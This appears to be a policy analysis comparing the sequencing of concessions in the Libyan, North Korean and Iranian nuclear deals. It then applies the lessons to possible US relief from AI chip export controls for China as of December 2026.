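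The second round began in February and dealt with most of the equipment. In March a ship took away more than 1,000 tonnes of it, including parts for thousands of centrifuges, a uranium conversion plant, and five Scud-C missiles with their launchers. The January flight had therefore carried between 2 and 3 percent of the total by weight. Russia took back 13 kilograms of highly enriched uranium that it had supplied as reactor fuel, about half the amount usually considered enough for one weapon. DeSutter put the quantity returned at more than 15 kilograms. Libya also destroyed more than 3,300 empty chemical bombs while inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention, counted them.

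In the third round the teams checked what Libya had told them. Over the whole effort they visited scores of sites, interviewed dozens of scientists and officials, and collected thousands of pages of documents. Donald Mahley, who ran the operation in Libya, recalled that their hosts took his teams to the places they asked to see, usually quickly. The last team left Libya on 20 September 2004.

American relief followed each round.

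| Libya's step | American relief that followed | Main relief still withheld |
| --- | --- | --- |
| January 2004: weapon designs, uranium gas, key centrifuges and missile guidance sets removed | 26 February: travel ban lifted, firms with old Libyan holdings allowed to negotiate their return | Trade, investment, flights, frozen assets, removal from the terrorism list |
| February and March 2004: 1,000 tonnes of equipment shipped out, empty bombs destroyed | 23 April: most trade and investment allowed. 28 June: US liaison office opened in Tripoli | Flights, frozen assets, removal from the terrorism list |
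| To September 2004: interviews and final checks | 20 September: national emergency ended, direct flights allowed, over $1 billion in assets released | Removal from the terrorism list, full diplomatic relations |
| After September 2004: remaining chemical stocks still to destroy | 15 May 2006: removal from the terrorism list and full diplomatic relations announced | Little of importance |

The release of frozen assets was worth less to Libya than it appears, because the assets were worth about as much as the Lockerbie instalment tied to the end of US sanctions. That instalment was $4 million for each of 270 victims, or $1.08 billion.

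International bodies were also lenient. In March 2004 the IAEA's board found that Libya had broken its safeguards agreement, but it welcomed Libya's cooperation and reported the breach to the Security Council "for information purposes only". The Council responded by commending Libya.

### How front-loaded was it?

Libya moved first in every round and gave up the most important things first. It could not easily recover a shipload of centrifuges, whereas a US president could restore most American sanctions by executive order. If the United States had stopped after January, Libya would have lost its weapon designs and much of its best equipment for nothing. The usual label is right in these respects.

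Libya never had to wait long for relief. The first relief came a month after the January flight, the second in the month after the ship sailed, and the third on the day the last team left. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Libya Got Off the List* describes both the concessions and the incentives as coming in stages. In the same nine months, ending in September 2004, Libya gave up nearly all of its nuclear programme and the United States ended most of its economic sanctions.

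Bush had told his negotiators to say that the United States would concede nothing until it had verified the irreversible end of the programmes. But he lifted the travel ban almost seven months before the teams finished verifying. DeSutter told Congress that there had been no deals beyond a mutual commitment to act in good faith, yet in the same testimony she matched each phase of disarmament with the relief it had earned. The Libyan sequence is better described as "relief alongside", in a few large and fast steps, with the disarming side always going first. "Relief after" was the American negotiating position, but only Libya's removal from the terrorism list followed that order.

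The United States mostly delivered relief without stalling in 2004, although the theory of commitment problems predicts that a state will stall once the other side has performed. It had several reasons to do so. Relief cost the Treasury almost nothing. The government had spent $2.5 million on helping Libya to disarm by April 2004, far less than it later spent on fuel oil for North Korea, and the money came from a flexible fund that let officials work quickly. Relief would also benefit Americans, because four US oil companies had left $2 billion of assets in Libya and the Lockerbie families were waiting for their second instalment.

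The administration also wanted Libya to be an example, and DeSutter hoped that Iran and North Korea would learn from it. Nephew (2018) argues in *Libya*, a study of how the sanctions ended, that relief has to look tangible and useful to governments that may face sanctions later. A government that expects to bargain with other states therefore has a reason to give the first one the relief it promised, even after that state has nothing left to concede, but only as long as it cares what the others learn from the deal.

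### Slow rewards and slow destruction

Libya stayed on the terrorism list for almost 20 months after the last verification team left. Besides affecting international loans, the listing barred arms sales and economic aid and restricted exports with military uses. Gaddafi probably caused much of this delay himself, although theory also predicts it. Ending support for terrorism had been part of the December agreement, and in June 2004 American officials disclosed evidence that his government had plotted in 2003 to assassinate Crown Prince Abdullah of Saudi Arabia. Before the president could remove Libya from the list, he had to certify to Congress that it had kept out of terrorism for six months.

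Libyan officials complained about the pace of relief anyway, and they could still hold up the destruction of Libya's chemical weapons. Libya had declared about 25 tonnes of mustard agent and 1,390 tonnes of the chemicals used to make such weapons. A bulldozer can crush empty bombs, but destroying mustard agent requires a special incinerator. In June 2007 Libya cancelled a contract under which the United States would have paid most of the cost of an incinerator. Its stated objections concerned liability, financing and ownership of the plant. An American official thought Gaddafi also resented the fuel oil promised to North Korea four months earlier for shutting down Yongbyon, because Kim Jong Il seemed to have got a better deal.

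In November 2009 Libya stopped a flight due to take its last highly enriched uranium, 5.2 kilograms in spent reactor fuel, to Russia. American experts warned that the material needed to leave within a month for safety and security. The American ambassador reported, in diplomatic cables that later leaked, that Saif al-Islam blamed the halt on the slow improvement in relations. The flight left in December.

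It is hard to tell how much the relief helped ordinary Libyans. Nephew finds that growth and investment rose after 2004, but oil exports rose too, which makes it difficult to say how much of the improvement came from the end of sanctions. Permission to trade also differs from a shipload of oil because it benefits a country only if companies choose to do business there.

Libya gave up its nuclear programme and longer-range missiles within months, but eliminating its chemical weapons took far longer. The first deadline for destroying them was April 2007, and Libya did not begin on the mustard agent until October 2010. It had destroyed about 54 percent of the agent by February 2011, when the machinery broke down as the country slid into civil war. Libya finished the mustard agent in January 2014, and the last precursor chemicals were destroyed in Germany by January 2018, 14 years after the announcement.

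Gaddafi had also hidden some of his chemical weapons. On 1 November 2011, after his fall, Libya's new authorities told the OPCW about two undeclared stockpiles. Tobey describes several hundred munitions filled with mustard agent, although all the bombs Libya declared in 2004 had been empty. The Arms Control Association's figures for 2013 include 1.6 tonnes of agent loaded in munitions, which would be about 6 percent of Libya's total mustard agent.

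That is a small quantity, and neither side used chemical weapons in the civil war. But the verification teams had missed filled weapons in a country that gave them better access than inspectors usually get. DeSutter had claimed only "reasonable certainty" and had warned that no verification could be absolute. Her judgement held up better on the nuclear programme, where the IAEA closed its investigation in 2008 with no outstanding issues.

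### The 2011 war and the promises of 2003

Protests against Gaddafi began in February 2011 and became an armed revolt within weeks. On 26 February the Security Council condemned his forces' attacks on civilians and imposed an arms embargo and financial restrictions. On 17 March it authorised a no-fly zone and military action to protect civilians. An American-led coalition began bombing two days later, and NATO then ran the campaign until October. Rebels found Gaddafi in Sirte on 20 October and killed him.

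The Belfer Center's policy brief *Lessons from Libya* argues that NATO aimed mainly to overthrow the government, even if that meant more harm to Libyans. It also argues that Gaddafi had not targeted civilians, which contradicts the Security Council's finding at the time. The first claim does not depend on the second. Whatever the governments involved intended in March, they were helping to remove Gaddafi well before his death in October. They supported the rebels and pressed him to step down, and NATO ended its operations only after he died.

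Whether this broke the 2003 bargain depends on what counts as part of it. The documented commitments concerned better relations and Libya's return to the international community, and the United States and Britain delivered on both for seven years. Britain's 2006 pledge concerned attacks with chemical or biological weapons, and nobody attacked Libya with either. No known text obliged Western governments to stay out of a Libyan civil war.

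Gaddafi may well have understood more than that. His son had asked for an assurance against overthrow, so when Gaddafi heard that he could trust the American president if he disarmed, he could reasonably have taken this as that assurance. But this is an inference about his state of mind. The claim that Western governments planned in 2003 to disarm him and attack later goes further, and their conduct in between counts against it. The European Union lifted its arms embargo on Libya in October 2004, and Britain promised to strengthen the country's defences.

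Many people also concluded, as North Korea did during the bombing, that Gaddafi fell because he had disarmed. That may be true, but the war alone doesn't prove it, since Libya was far from a working nuclear weapon in 2003 and might not have had one by 2011 even if it had kept its program. It still had roughly 11 tonnes of declared mustard agent when the bombing began, which did not deter the coalition.

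A commitment problem can arise even if no one lied. In 2011 a different American president was responding to a crisis that nobody had foreseen in 2003, and nothing in the earlier bargain would have deterred him from intervening. Libya's concessions also proved harder to reverse than the other side's. The Security Council imposed new sanctions in the same month that the protests began, while the centrifuges had been out of Libya for seven years.

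## How much of the difference the order explains

Two deals that paired each side's steps over years left North Korea with nuclear weapons, while Libya gave up its nuclear programme in about nine months. The July 2015 nuclear deal with Iran followed a third pattern. The United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Germany agreed to end the nuclear-related sanctions on a single day, once the IAEA had confirmed that Iran had taken several large first steps. They also kept a quick way to restore the UN's sanctions.

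| | Agreed Framework, 1994 | Six-Party Talks, 2005–09 | Libya, 2003–04 | Iran deal, 2015 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What the state gave up | Eight years of plutonium production and two unfinished reactors | 21 months of production, plus most of the disablement work | Its nuclear programme and longer-range missiles, with chemical weapons following over 14 years | Two-thirds of its centrifuges, most of its enriched uranium and a reactor core |
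| When inspectors verified it | The freeze within weeks, past production never | The shutdown within days, the declaration never | Within nine months, except for chemical weapons | Before the main relief |
| When relief came | Oil from the third month, reactors never | Oil in instalments, often late | In three rounds, each soon after a Libyan step | Mostly on 16 January 2016 |
| How hard the state's steps were to undo | Easy: the reactor was running again in about a month | Easy for reprocessing, harder for the reactor | Very hard: the equipment had left the country | Mixed: the uranium had left, but the centrifuges were in storage in Iran |
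| How hard the relief was to undo | Easy to stop the oil, impossible to recover it | The same for oil; Washington took nine years to restore the terrorism listing | Easy in law, by executive order | Easy: one president could restore US sanctions |
| Result | Collapse in 2002–03 | Collapse in 2009 | Nuclear disarmament, then Gaddafi's overthrow in 2011 | US withdrawal in 2018, then Iranian expansion |

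### Does front-loading work and phasing fail?

Libya's relief came in stages, as North Korea's did, but Libya's deal had fewer, larger and faster steps, and Libya always went first. The two results alone therefore don't show that front-loaded disarmament works and phased reciprocity fails.

Gaddafi also completed a clearly phased bargain, the five-year Lockerbie settlement. He finished both a slow deal and a fast one, which suggests that he mattered more than the order of concessions did. The comparison is imperfect because the Lockerbie settlement required Libya to give up two suspects and $2.7 billion, which do not protect a government from attack as a weapon might.

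Iran also made its concessions first, and its deal lasted only 28 months after the sanctions ended. If Lockerbie counts, front-loading has succeeded once and failed once, and phasing has succeeded once and failed twice. Reclassifying a single case would change which order looks better.

The answer also depends on what counts as success. Libya had no working plant, so its deal stopped a programme that might have produced a bomb years later or never. The Agreed Framework stopped construction of two reactors that could have made enough plutonium for dozens of bombs a year. If North Korea would otherwise have finished them, the Agreed Framework, though it collapsed, prevented more weapons than the successful Libyan deal.

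### What else differed between Libya and North Korea

Libya had much less to give up than North Korea. American teams removed more than 4,000 centrifuges from Libya, according to Ploughshares Fund's *How We Dodged Libya's Nuclear Bullet*, but these were largely unassembled. North Korea had a working reactor and reprocessing plant in 1994. Davenport and Atlas (2018) estimate in *‘Libya Model’ Upsets Summit Planning* that it also had 10 to 20 warheads by 2018.

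The condition of each programme also limited the order in which concessions could be made. One ship carried away most of Libya's equipment, whereas dismantling Yongbyon would take years. North Korea could have shipped out its plutonium sooner, but it could not have completed the whole exchange within months as Libya did.

Sanctions hurt Libya more than North Korea because Libya depended on oil exports and wanted foreign investment. Nephew finds that Libya's growth had petered out, though without the collapse that wide-ranging sanctions are meant to cause, and notes that Libyan officials named the sanctions as part of their reasoning. Perkovich (2015), in *Why the Iran Nuclear Deal Is Not the North Korea Deal*, points out that North Korea had no businesses or voters able to press for relief, and that relief would have opened up few economic prospects. Sanctions relief later mattered more to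 North Korea. The UN banned most of its exports in 2016 and 2017, and by 2019 relief was the main thing it wanted from the United States.

The invasion of Iraq gave both Libya and North Korea a reason to be afraid. Ploughshares Fund doubts that Gaddafi expected American troops in Tripoli, though it accepts that 250,000 of them in the region must have had some effect, and Nephew thinks fear of invasion may have been a major factor. But the invasion did not persuade North Korea to disarm, and 15 years later its officials were still citing Iraq as a reason to keep the bomb. North Korea could react differently because its artillery could devastate Seoul. Fear can therefore explain the different outcomes only in combination with each country's military position.

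North Korea also had a patron in China, its main economic and political partner, which, like South Korea, opposed military action against it. Perkovich adds that China welcomed the nuclear talks but worried that normal relations between North Korea and the United States might lead to a unified Korea with American troops in it. Libya had sympathisers in Africa and the Arab world who helped weaken the UN sanctions, but it had no powerful neighbour to keep it supplied.

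The two governments probably also wanted different things. Gaddafi seems to have decided that Western investment was worth more to him than weapons he did not yet have. North Korea was weaker than all its neighbours, and in Perkovich's view its leaders saw no better way to deter an attack than nuclear weapons. Carrying out the Agreed Framework in full would have left them little to bargain with.

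This last explanation is circular if the only evidence that Gaddafi wanted to disarm is that he did. Libya's 1999 offer to give up its chemical weapons is better evidence because it came four years before the deal. But the offer covered only one of his weapons programmes, and he was buying centrifuges at the time.

### Which states accept a front-loaded deal

If Gaddafi had already decided to trade his weapons away, the order of concessions may explain little of the result. A state that still wants its weapons will usually refuse to give them up first, so there is a selection effect: the states that accept deals requiring them to disarm first tend to be those that would have disarmed under almost any terms.

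Front-loaded and phased deals can have very different success rates even when the order of concessions has no effect. Suppose that 20 of 100 states are willing to disarm and 80 are reluctant. Whichever deal they sign, 90 percent of the willing states and 10 percent of the reluctant ones finish disarming. If only the 20 willing states accept a front-loaded deal, 18 of them finish, a success rate of 90 percent. If all 100 accept a phased deal, 26 finish (18 willing and 8 reluctant), or 26 percent. Front-loading looks more than three times as effective because the reluctant states didn't sign, although it disarms eight fewer states.

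Selection also affects the side that demands the order. The United States asked North Korea for complete dismantlement first in 2003 and 2004, and turned to phased steps after North Korea refused. It could insist that Libya accept verification before relief because Libya was in a weaker position, particularly after the seizure of the centrifuge parts on the *BBC China*. The circumstances that determine whether a deal succeeds therefore also help determine the order of its concessions.

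Libya only partly fits the selection explanation. It initially demanded relief before it would make concessions, which suggests that it had decided to trade but not to go first, and it hid some chemical weapons even after it agreed to disarm. Without the seizure, it might have held out for a slower exchange, and nobody can know whether it would have completed one.

### North Korea and the "Libya model"

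In 2018 American officials proposed Libya's order to North Korea, which came close to testing a different order on the same country.

On 22 March 2011, three days after the bombing of Libya began, a North Korean foreign ministry spokesman called Libya's nuclear dismantlement "a mode of aggression". He said the United States had coaxed Libya into disarming with promises of security and better relations, according to the translation in Workers World's *Koreans say Libya proves need for strong defense*. A news report reproduced by National Review (2011) translates "a mode of aggression" as "an invasion tactic to disarm the country".

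The spokesman also said that a country's own strength was the only way to keep the peace (quoted in Snyder 2011, *The “Libya Model” and What’s Next in North Korea*). Snyder notes that the United States had held Libya up to North Korea as an example years earlier, but North Korea rejected it and tested a bomb in 2006. The 2011 war cannot explain those choices, though it may have reinforced them. The disarmament analyst Rebecca Johnson calls it a "baseless lesson" that giving up nuclear weapons led to Gaddafi's death. She may be right, but what North Korea's leaders believed about Libya is more useful for predicting what they would accept.

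John Bolton, Trump's national security adviser, told CBS on 28 April 2018 that the administration was "looking at the Libya model". According to Davenport and Atlas, that model would have required Kim Jong Un to give up his nuclear programme quickly, before receiving any concessions. The real Libyan sequence was more generous, because relief began well before the verification teams finished.

Kim Gye Gwan, North Korea's first vice foreign minister and a former negotiator in the Six-Party Talks, replied on 16 May. In the full text, published by the Korea Policy Institute as *Imperiled DPRK-US Summit* (2018), he rejected the formula of "abandoning nuclear weapons first, compensating afterwards". He called it absurd to compare a nuclear-armed state with Libya, which had been at an initial stage of nuclear development, and accused American officials of wanting to impose the fate of Libya or Iraq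 on his country. Trump had pulled out of the Iran deal eight days earlier, though Kim did not mention Iran.

Trump then made the phrase "Libya model" harder to interpret. He apparently took it to mean the 2011 war, said "we decimated that country", and warned that North Korea would meet the same fate if it made no deal. Vice President Mike Pence repeated the warning on 21 May. North Korea replied angrily, and Trump cancelled the planned summit on 24 May, hours after North Korea had blown up tunnels at its nuclear test site with no international inspectors present. Trump and Kim Jong Un still met in Singapore on 12 June.

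North Korea was therefore rejecting both an order of concessions and a threat. It may also have been bargaining over status, since the Council on Foreign Relations' *North Korea’s May 16, 2018 Statements and Their Implications* (2018) interprets Kim's statement as a bid to negotiate on an equal footing as a nuclear state. But North Korea had refused the same order in 2003 and 2004, before the Libyan war and before its first nuclear test, which makes it more likely that the order itself was a large part of the objection.

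After the Singapore summit, the United States still refused North Korea any sanctions relief until it had disarmed completely. Davenport (2019), in *Trump-Kim Summit Ends With No Deal*, thinks this contributed to the stalemate that followed. But by February 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo was saying that sanctions could ease if North Korea "substantially reduced" its programme.

The second summit, in Hanoi on 27 and 28 February, failed anyway. Trump said North Korea wanted all sanctions lifted in return for giving up only part of its programme. North Korea's foreign minister, Ri Yong Ho, said his country had asked for partial relief and offered to dismantle permanently all the plants at Yongbyon that made nuclear material, with American experts watching. He said the United States had demanded "one more measure".

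Both accounts may be nearly accurate. Ri named only five of the 11 UN sanctions resolutions, but those five, from 2016 and 2017, contained most of the restrictions that hurt North Korea's economy. Yongbyon was also only part of the nuclear programme, and Trump told reporters that the Americans had surprised the North Koreans by knowing about another enrichment site.

The dispute at Hanoi was mainly about how much sanctions relief North Korea should get for how much of its nuclear programme. Order also mattered, because each side feared what would happen after such a large trade. Davenport argues that lifting all the sanctions for part of the programme would have left the United States with far less leverage over the rest. North Korea would have lost its best-known plants while still depending on Washington's goodwill.

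Trump had not entirely abandoned the Libyan approach either. On the day the talks collapsed, he gave Kim Jong Un a paper calling on North Korea to transfer its nuclear weapons and bomb fuel to the United States, according to Reuters' *With a piece of paper, Trump called on Kim to hand over* (2019). A smaller trade of limited sanctions relief for a verified halt at Yongbyon might have avoided the problem. But neither leader accepted one, so Hanoi provides no evidence of how one would have gone.

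### Iran: relief on a set day

The 2015 Iran deal began with a smaller exchange. Under an interim agreement of November 2013, Iran stopped expanding its enrichment programme and stopped enriching uranium to 20 percent, and the other parties gave it limited sanctions relief.

The main deal then required Iran to act first on a much larger scale. According to the Arms Control Association's *The Nonproliferation Impact of Iran Nuclear Deal Implementation Day* (2016), Iran removed more than 13,000 centrifuges and stored them under IAEA seal, filled the core of its unfinished reactor at Arak with cement, and reduced its low-enriched uranium to no more than 300 kilograms. The number of centrifuges at the Natanz plant fell from over 16,000 to 5,060, according to Davenport's *The P5+1 and Iran Nuclear Deal Alert, January 21*.

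On 16 January 2016 the IAEA (2016) announced that its inspectors had verified that Iran had taken all the required measures, and the sanctions ended the same day. Iran had a list of tasks and a known reward for finishing them, and an outside body decided whether it had finished. This arrangement avoided the kind of argument that arose in the Six-Party Talks over how much oil each disablement action had earned.

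Before these steps, Iran would have needed roughly three months to make enough material for one bomb, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations briefing *Iran deal Implementation Day*. The Obama administration put the time afterwards at about a year. The Arms Control Association calculates that Iran would otherwise have had nearly 15,000 centrifuges running by January 2016. That figure may be too high, because the association assumed Iran would have kept expanding at its fastest pace.

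Iran also kept meeting its commitments after its relief arrived. In January 2017 the IAEA confirmed that Iran had removed surplus centrifuges and equipment from its underground plant at Fordow (US Department of Energy, 2017). This fits the theory reasonably well, since Iran still had something to lose. Any participant that judged Iran to be breaking the deal could trigger the return of the UN sanctions, a procedure called snapback (Covington, *Reimposition of UN Mandated Sanctions Against Iran*, 2025). The sanctions would come back after 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them off, and any permanent member could veto that vote, so Russia and China could not protect Iran. Snapback's weakness was that it offered no small penalty for a small breach.

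It also guarded only against violations by Iran. On 8 May 2018 Trump withdrew from the deal and began restoring American sanctions, although the IAEA had been reporting that Iran was keeping to the limits. He objected that many of the limits would expire and that the deal did not cover missiles. Iran had no equivalent of snapback to use against the United States.

In April 2015, Perkovich suggested that Iran might well be motivated to keep its side of the deal, while the United States might find it harder to deliver than it had with North Korea. He was right about the result, though he expected Congress to be the main obstacle.

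Iran could retaliate only by rebuilding. It waited a year, then exceeded the limits one after another, and in 2021 it began enriching uranium to 60 percent. Its stored centrifuges gave it a way to punish a breach, but the prospect that it would reinstall them did not deter Trump.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to up to 60 percent, enough for ten weapons if enriched further, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. That month Israel and then the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants. Britain, France and Germany triggered snapback in August, and the UN sanctions returned on 28 September. Snapback worked as designed, but it restored only the sanctions. Iran moved to suspend an inspection agreement it had just made with the IAEA, as Arms Control Association's *Iran to Suspend IAEA Deal After UN Sanctions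 Return* reports.

The United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A memorandum in June, meant to end the war, would have waived sanctions without permanently ending them and required Iran at least to dilute its enriched uranium, according to AP's *US and Iran sign initial deal to end war, ease sanctions* (2026). But the text that American officials released committed Iran only to discussing how to deal with the uranium, during 60 days of talks on a final agreement (AzerNEWS's *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026)). The memorandum soon collapsed in a dispute over shipping through the Strait of Hormuz (The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026)).

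By November Iran and the IAEA were arguing about the order of concessions. Iran's deputy foreign minister said that inspectors would not return to the bombed sites until the war had ended for good and Iran's conditions had been met (La Nouvelle Tribune, *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA*, 2026). The IAEA wanted access without delay and suggested "incremental steps" towards it (Hürriyet Daily News, *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*). Its only inspections in Iran in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power plant (Murphy, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, 2026). On 1 December Trump said that the United States was no longer seeking an agreement (Business Standard, *US no longer seeking agreement with Iran, wants end to war*).

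Iran had kept its nuclear deal for more than two years when it lost the sanctions relief it had earned. The bombing came later, after Iran had rebuilt its nuclear programme, so Iran was not attacked for keeping the deal. Its case therefore only partly supports the conclusion other governments may draw from Libya and Iran, that a state which disarms first can expect an attack later.

### How far the cases can separate order from circumstance

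Libya and North Korea differed in the order of concessions in their deals, but also in the state of their programmes, their exposure to sanctions, their ability to deter an attack, their patrons and their rulers' aims. All of these differences made disarmament more likely in Libya. A comparison of only two countries cannot show how much each difference contributed, however detailed the history.

Comparisons that hold something constant, such as the country, are more useful. North Korea signed phased deals in 1994, 2005 and 2007, and refused to disarm first in 2003–04 and 2018. This is reasonable evidence that the order affected whether it would sign a deal, but weaker evidence about what would have happened after signing, because North Korea never tried disarming first.

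Libya and Iran both made their concessions first, but Libya kept most of its sanctions relief until 2011, while Iran lost much of its relief after a change of president in Washington. Something besides the order must explain that difference. The order did affect what each state could do when relations broke down. North Korea restarted its plants and Iran brought back its centrifuges, but Libya had no nuclear programme left to restart.

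None of these deals involved a state that had working weapons and a powerful patron and agreed to disarm first. Such a state would be a much better test of front-loading than Libya was.

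## Relief on AI chip controls: what can be granted and taken back

The United States can offer China relief only from chip controls it still applies. As of early December 2026, it blocks sales of Nvidia's best AI chips, restricts renting them in data centres abroad, and limits exports of equipment for making advanced chips. China has not offered a compute limit in return for relief from any of these controls, so the trade remains hypothetical.

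### The controls in December 2026

China is allowed to buy some American AI chips. In The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says the H200, Nvidia's second-tier AI chip, is the most advanced one China can get under licence, and notes "a paucity of orders". The Commerce Department considers licence applications for certain less powerful chips case by case and refuses the rest by default.

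Until November, Chinese companies could rent computing time on advanced AI chips that they could not buy. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) traces this business to an October 2023 rule, which barred exports of advanced chips to third countries if the chips were "for an entity" headquartered in China. The rule did not say whether renting out a chip's computing time counted. Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand soon ranked among the top importers of advanced American AI chips.

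Commerce closed most of this gap with a rule issued on 16 November 2026 and effective three days later. As A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) explains, a supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre abroad if it knows the site gives Chinese companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance (TPP). Most shipments of such chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, because Commerce thinks too many chips reach China from those countries.

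A chip's TPP is how many trillion operations it can perform per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, its leading chip of 2022, performs about 990 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 15,800. The threshold therefore equals about 760 H100s, and ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* gives the same figure. It also equals about 330 of Nvidia's newer B200s, which each have a TPP of about 36,000. A training run of 10^26 FLOP would take about a month on 100,000 H100s and more than ten years on 760.

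A company cannot avoid the threshold by spreading its work over several connected sites. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce adds up the capacity of "linked data centers" that work as one pool. Data centres that already rent a significant volume to Chinese companies have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. But the rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts systems that only recommend products or content.

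The rule may not last in its present form. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that Commerce used to advise that selling computing time fell outside its export regulations, and that it had lobbied for a bill to extend its authority. The lobbying suggests that Commerce doubted it already had the power. Yet Commerce now claims that its 2023 rule had prohibited these rentals all along. If a court rejected that claim and struck down the new rule, the administration would have no restriction on rentals left to trade.

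Enforcement is also in doubt. ChinaTalk thinks the rule could greatly slow Chinese AI, but doubts whether Commerce will apply it. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, an opponent of strict chip controls, resigned in November over his relationship with a former executive of a Singapore company under investigation for suspected chip smuggling. Trump lobbied for his return, and Nvidia reinstated him on 23 November. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, expects US policy to settle between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them firmly.

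China has threatened to retaliate but has not done so. On 17 November its Commerce Ministry said the rule violated understandings between the two presidents and promised countermeasures "if the US persists", according to The Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions*. A week later China extended the suspension of its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States. The suspension now expires on 27 January 2027, according to The Straits Times' *China extends pause on US minerals ban to maintain truce* (2026). The two countries' tariff truce and China's pause on new rare-earth controls both expire on 10 January.

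The original suspension of the minerals ban ran for about a year, and the extension adds only two months, so China can soon decide again. If it does nothing, the ban returns. In Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*, Zhao Minghao of Fudan University says Beijing keeps "a re-escalation switch" in case Washington tightens chip controls further.

### What the two governments are discussing

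Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead a dialogue on AI that began this year. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A divided Trump team closes ranks ahead of AI talks with China*, their agenda for November covered safety protocols, standards for testing advanced models and a direct channel for emergencies. American officials said export controls were not up for negotiation. Their earlier talks had produced few tangible results. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert.

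At their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that involve AI. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor this. Bessent said the agreement would not affect the two countries' competition for AI supremacy.

Neither government has accepted slowing or capping AI development. Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, although he also told Fox News that he and Xi both want moderate safety rules, according to CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce*. China says it wants specialised AI for industry, not an all-powerful general system. If that is true, a cap on the largest training runs should hold it back relatively little, but China has not proposed one.

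A trade of chips for compute limits would therefore require both governments to negotiate over something they now exclude from talks. The American position is probably less firm than the Chinese one, because the Trump administration has bargained with chip controls before.

### The H20 and H200 openings

Nvidia designed the H20 in 2023 to stay within the US export limits of the time. Nvidia cut the chip's computing power, which made it poor for training large models, but gave it memory well suited to running them. On 9 April 2025, the day Trump raised tariffs on China to 125 percent, the Commerce Department told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China. Three months later, the White House assured Nvidia that it would get its licences.

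The administration never gave a consistent account of what it had received in return. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future*, written that July, records that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the reversal as a concession in exchange for access to Chinese rare-earth magnets. Bessent had earlier told the Senate that there would be "no quid pro quo on chips for rare earths". In August Nvidia agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from the sales.

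On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and allowed sales of the H200 to approved Chinese companies in return for a 25 percent share of the revenue. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies (FDD), a Washington think tank that opposed the decision, estimated that the H200 was nearly six times as powerful as the H20. FDD's *Rolling Back Export Controls, U.S. Offers China Powerful AI Chips* (2025) also cites reports that Chinese authorities would limit purchases of some of the approved chips and exclude them from subsidy programmes.

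The United States did not ask China to limit its computing power in either case. Both times, it granted relief first and required no second step from China.

China has bought little, which Bessent attributes to its effort to build its own chip industry. Beijing could steer buyers away with energy-efficiency rules it issued in 2024. The rules technically barred new H20 installations, though Rhodium Group could not tell whether officials would enforce them.

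But Chinese companies also had a better option than the H200. ChinaTalk cites an analysis by Will DePue, formerly of OpenAI, which found signs that four Chinese laboratories had used Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips for six leading models. They could obtain those chips only by renting or smuggling them. A company that can rent a Blackwell in Malaysia has less reason to ask two governments for permission to buy an H200, so the low orders are weak evidence that China can do without American chips. If Commerce enforces the November rule and H200 orders rise, rentals were probably keeping them low. If orders stay low despite enforcement, the drive for self-reliance explains more of the weak demand.

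The openings also weakened the American bargaining position. China can already get H200s without a compute limit, so it is unlikely to accept one in exchange for them. The United States would have to offer better chips or let China rent chips again. Otherwise, it would have to withdraw the H200 licences and then offer them back, and China would probably treat the withdrawal as a new hostile act.

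### How easily the United States could withdraw relief

The table ranks four forms of relief from the easiest to withdraw to the hardest.

| Relief | How the United States would withdraw it | What China would keep | Closest counterpart in the nuclear deals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rented access | Have the operator close the account | Models it had already trained | Fuel oil |
| Chip sales under annual licences | Let the licences lapse | Every chip delivered, for years | Fuel oil while shipments continue, a finished reactor afterwards |
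| Repeal of a control | Write a new rule | Whatever companies bought or rented in the meantime | Removal from the terrorism list |
| Chipmaking tools and know-how | Stop parts, servicing and updates | The machines, the skills and all the chips they make | A finished reactor, but with far less dependence on foreign supplies |

Rental comes first because it can stop at once and because computing time, unlike the oil in the North Korean deal, can't be stored for later. But the customer can copy a model trained on rented chips to China as a file. If a company rents 100,000 H100s for a month and finishes a large training run, closing its account the next day doesn't recover the model. The threat to cut off access works only on runs that are in progress or haven't started.

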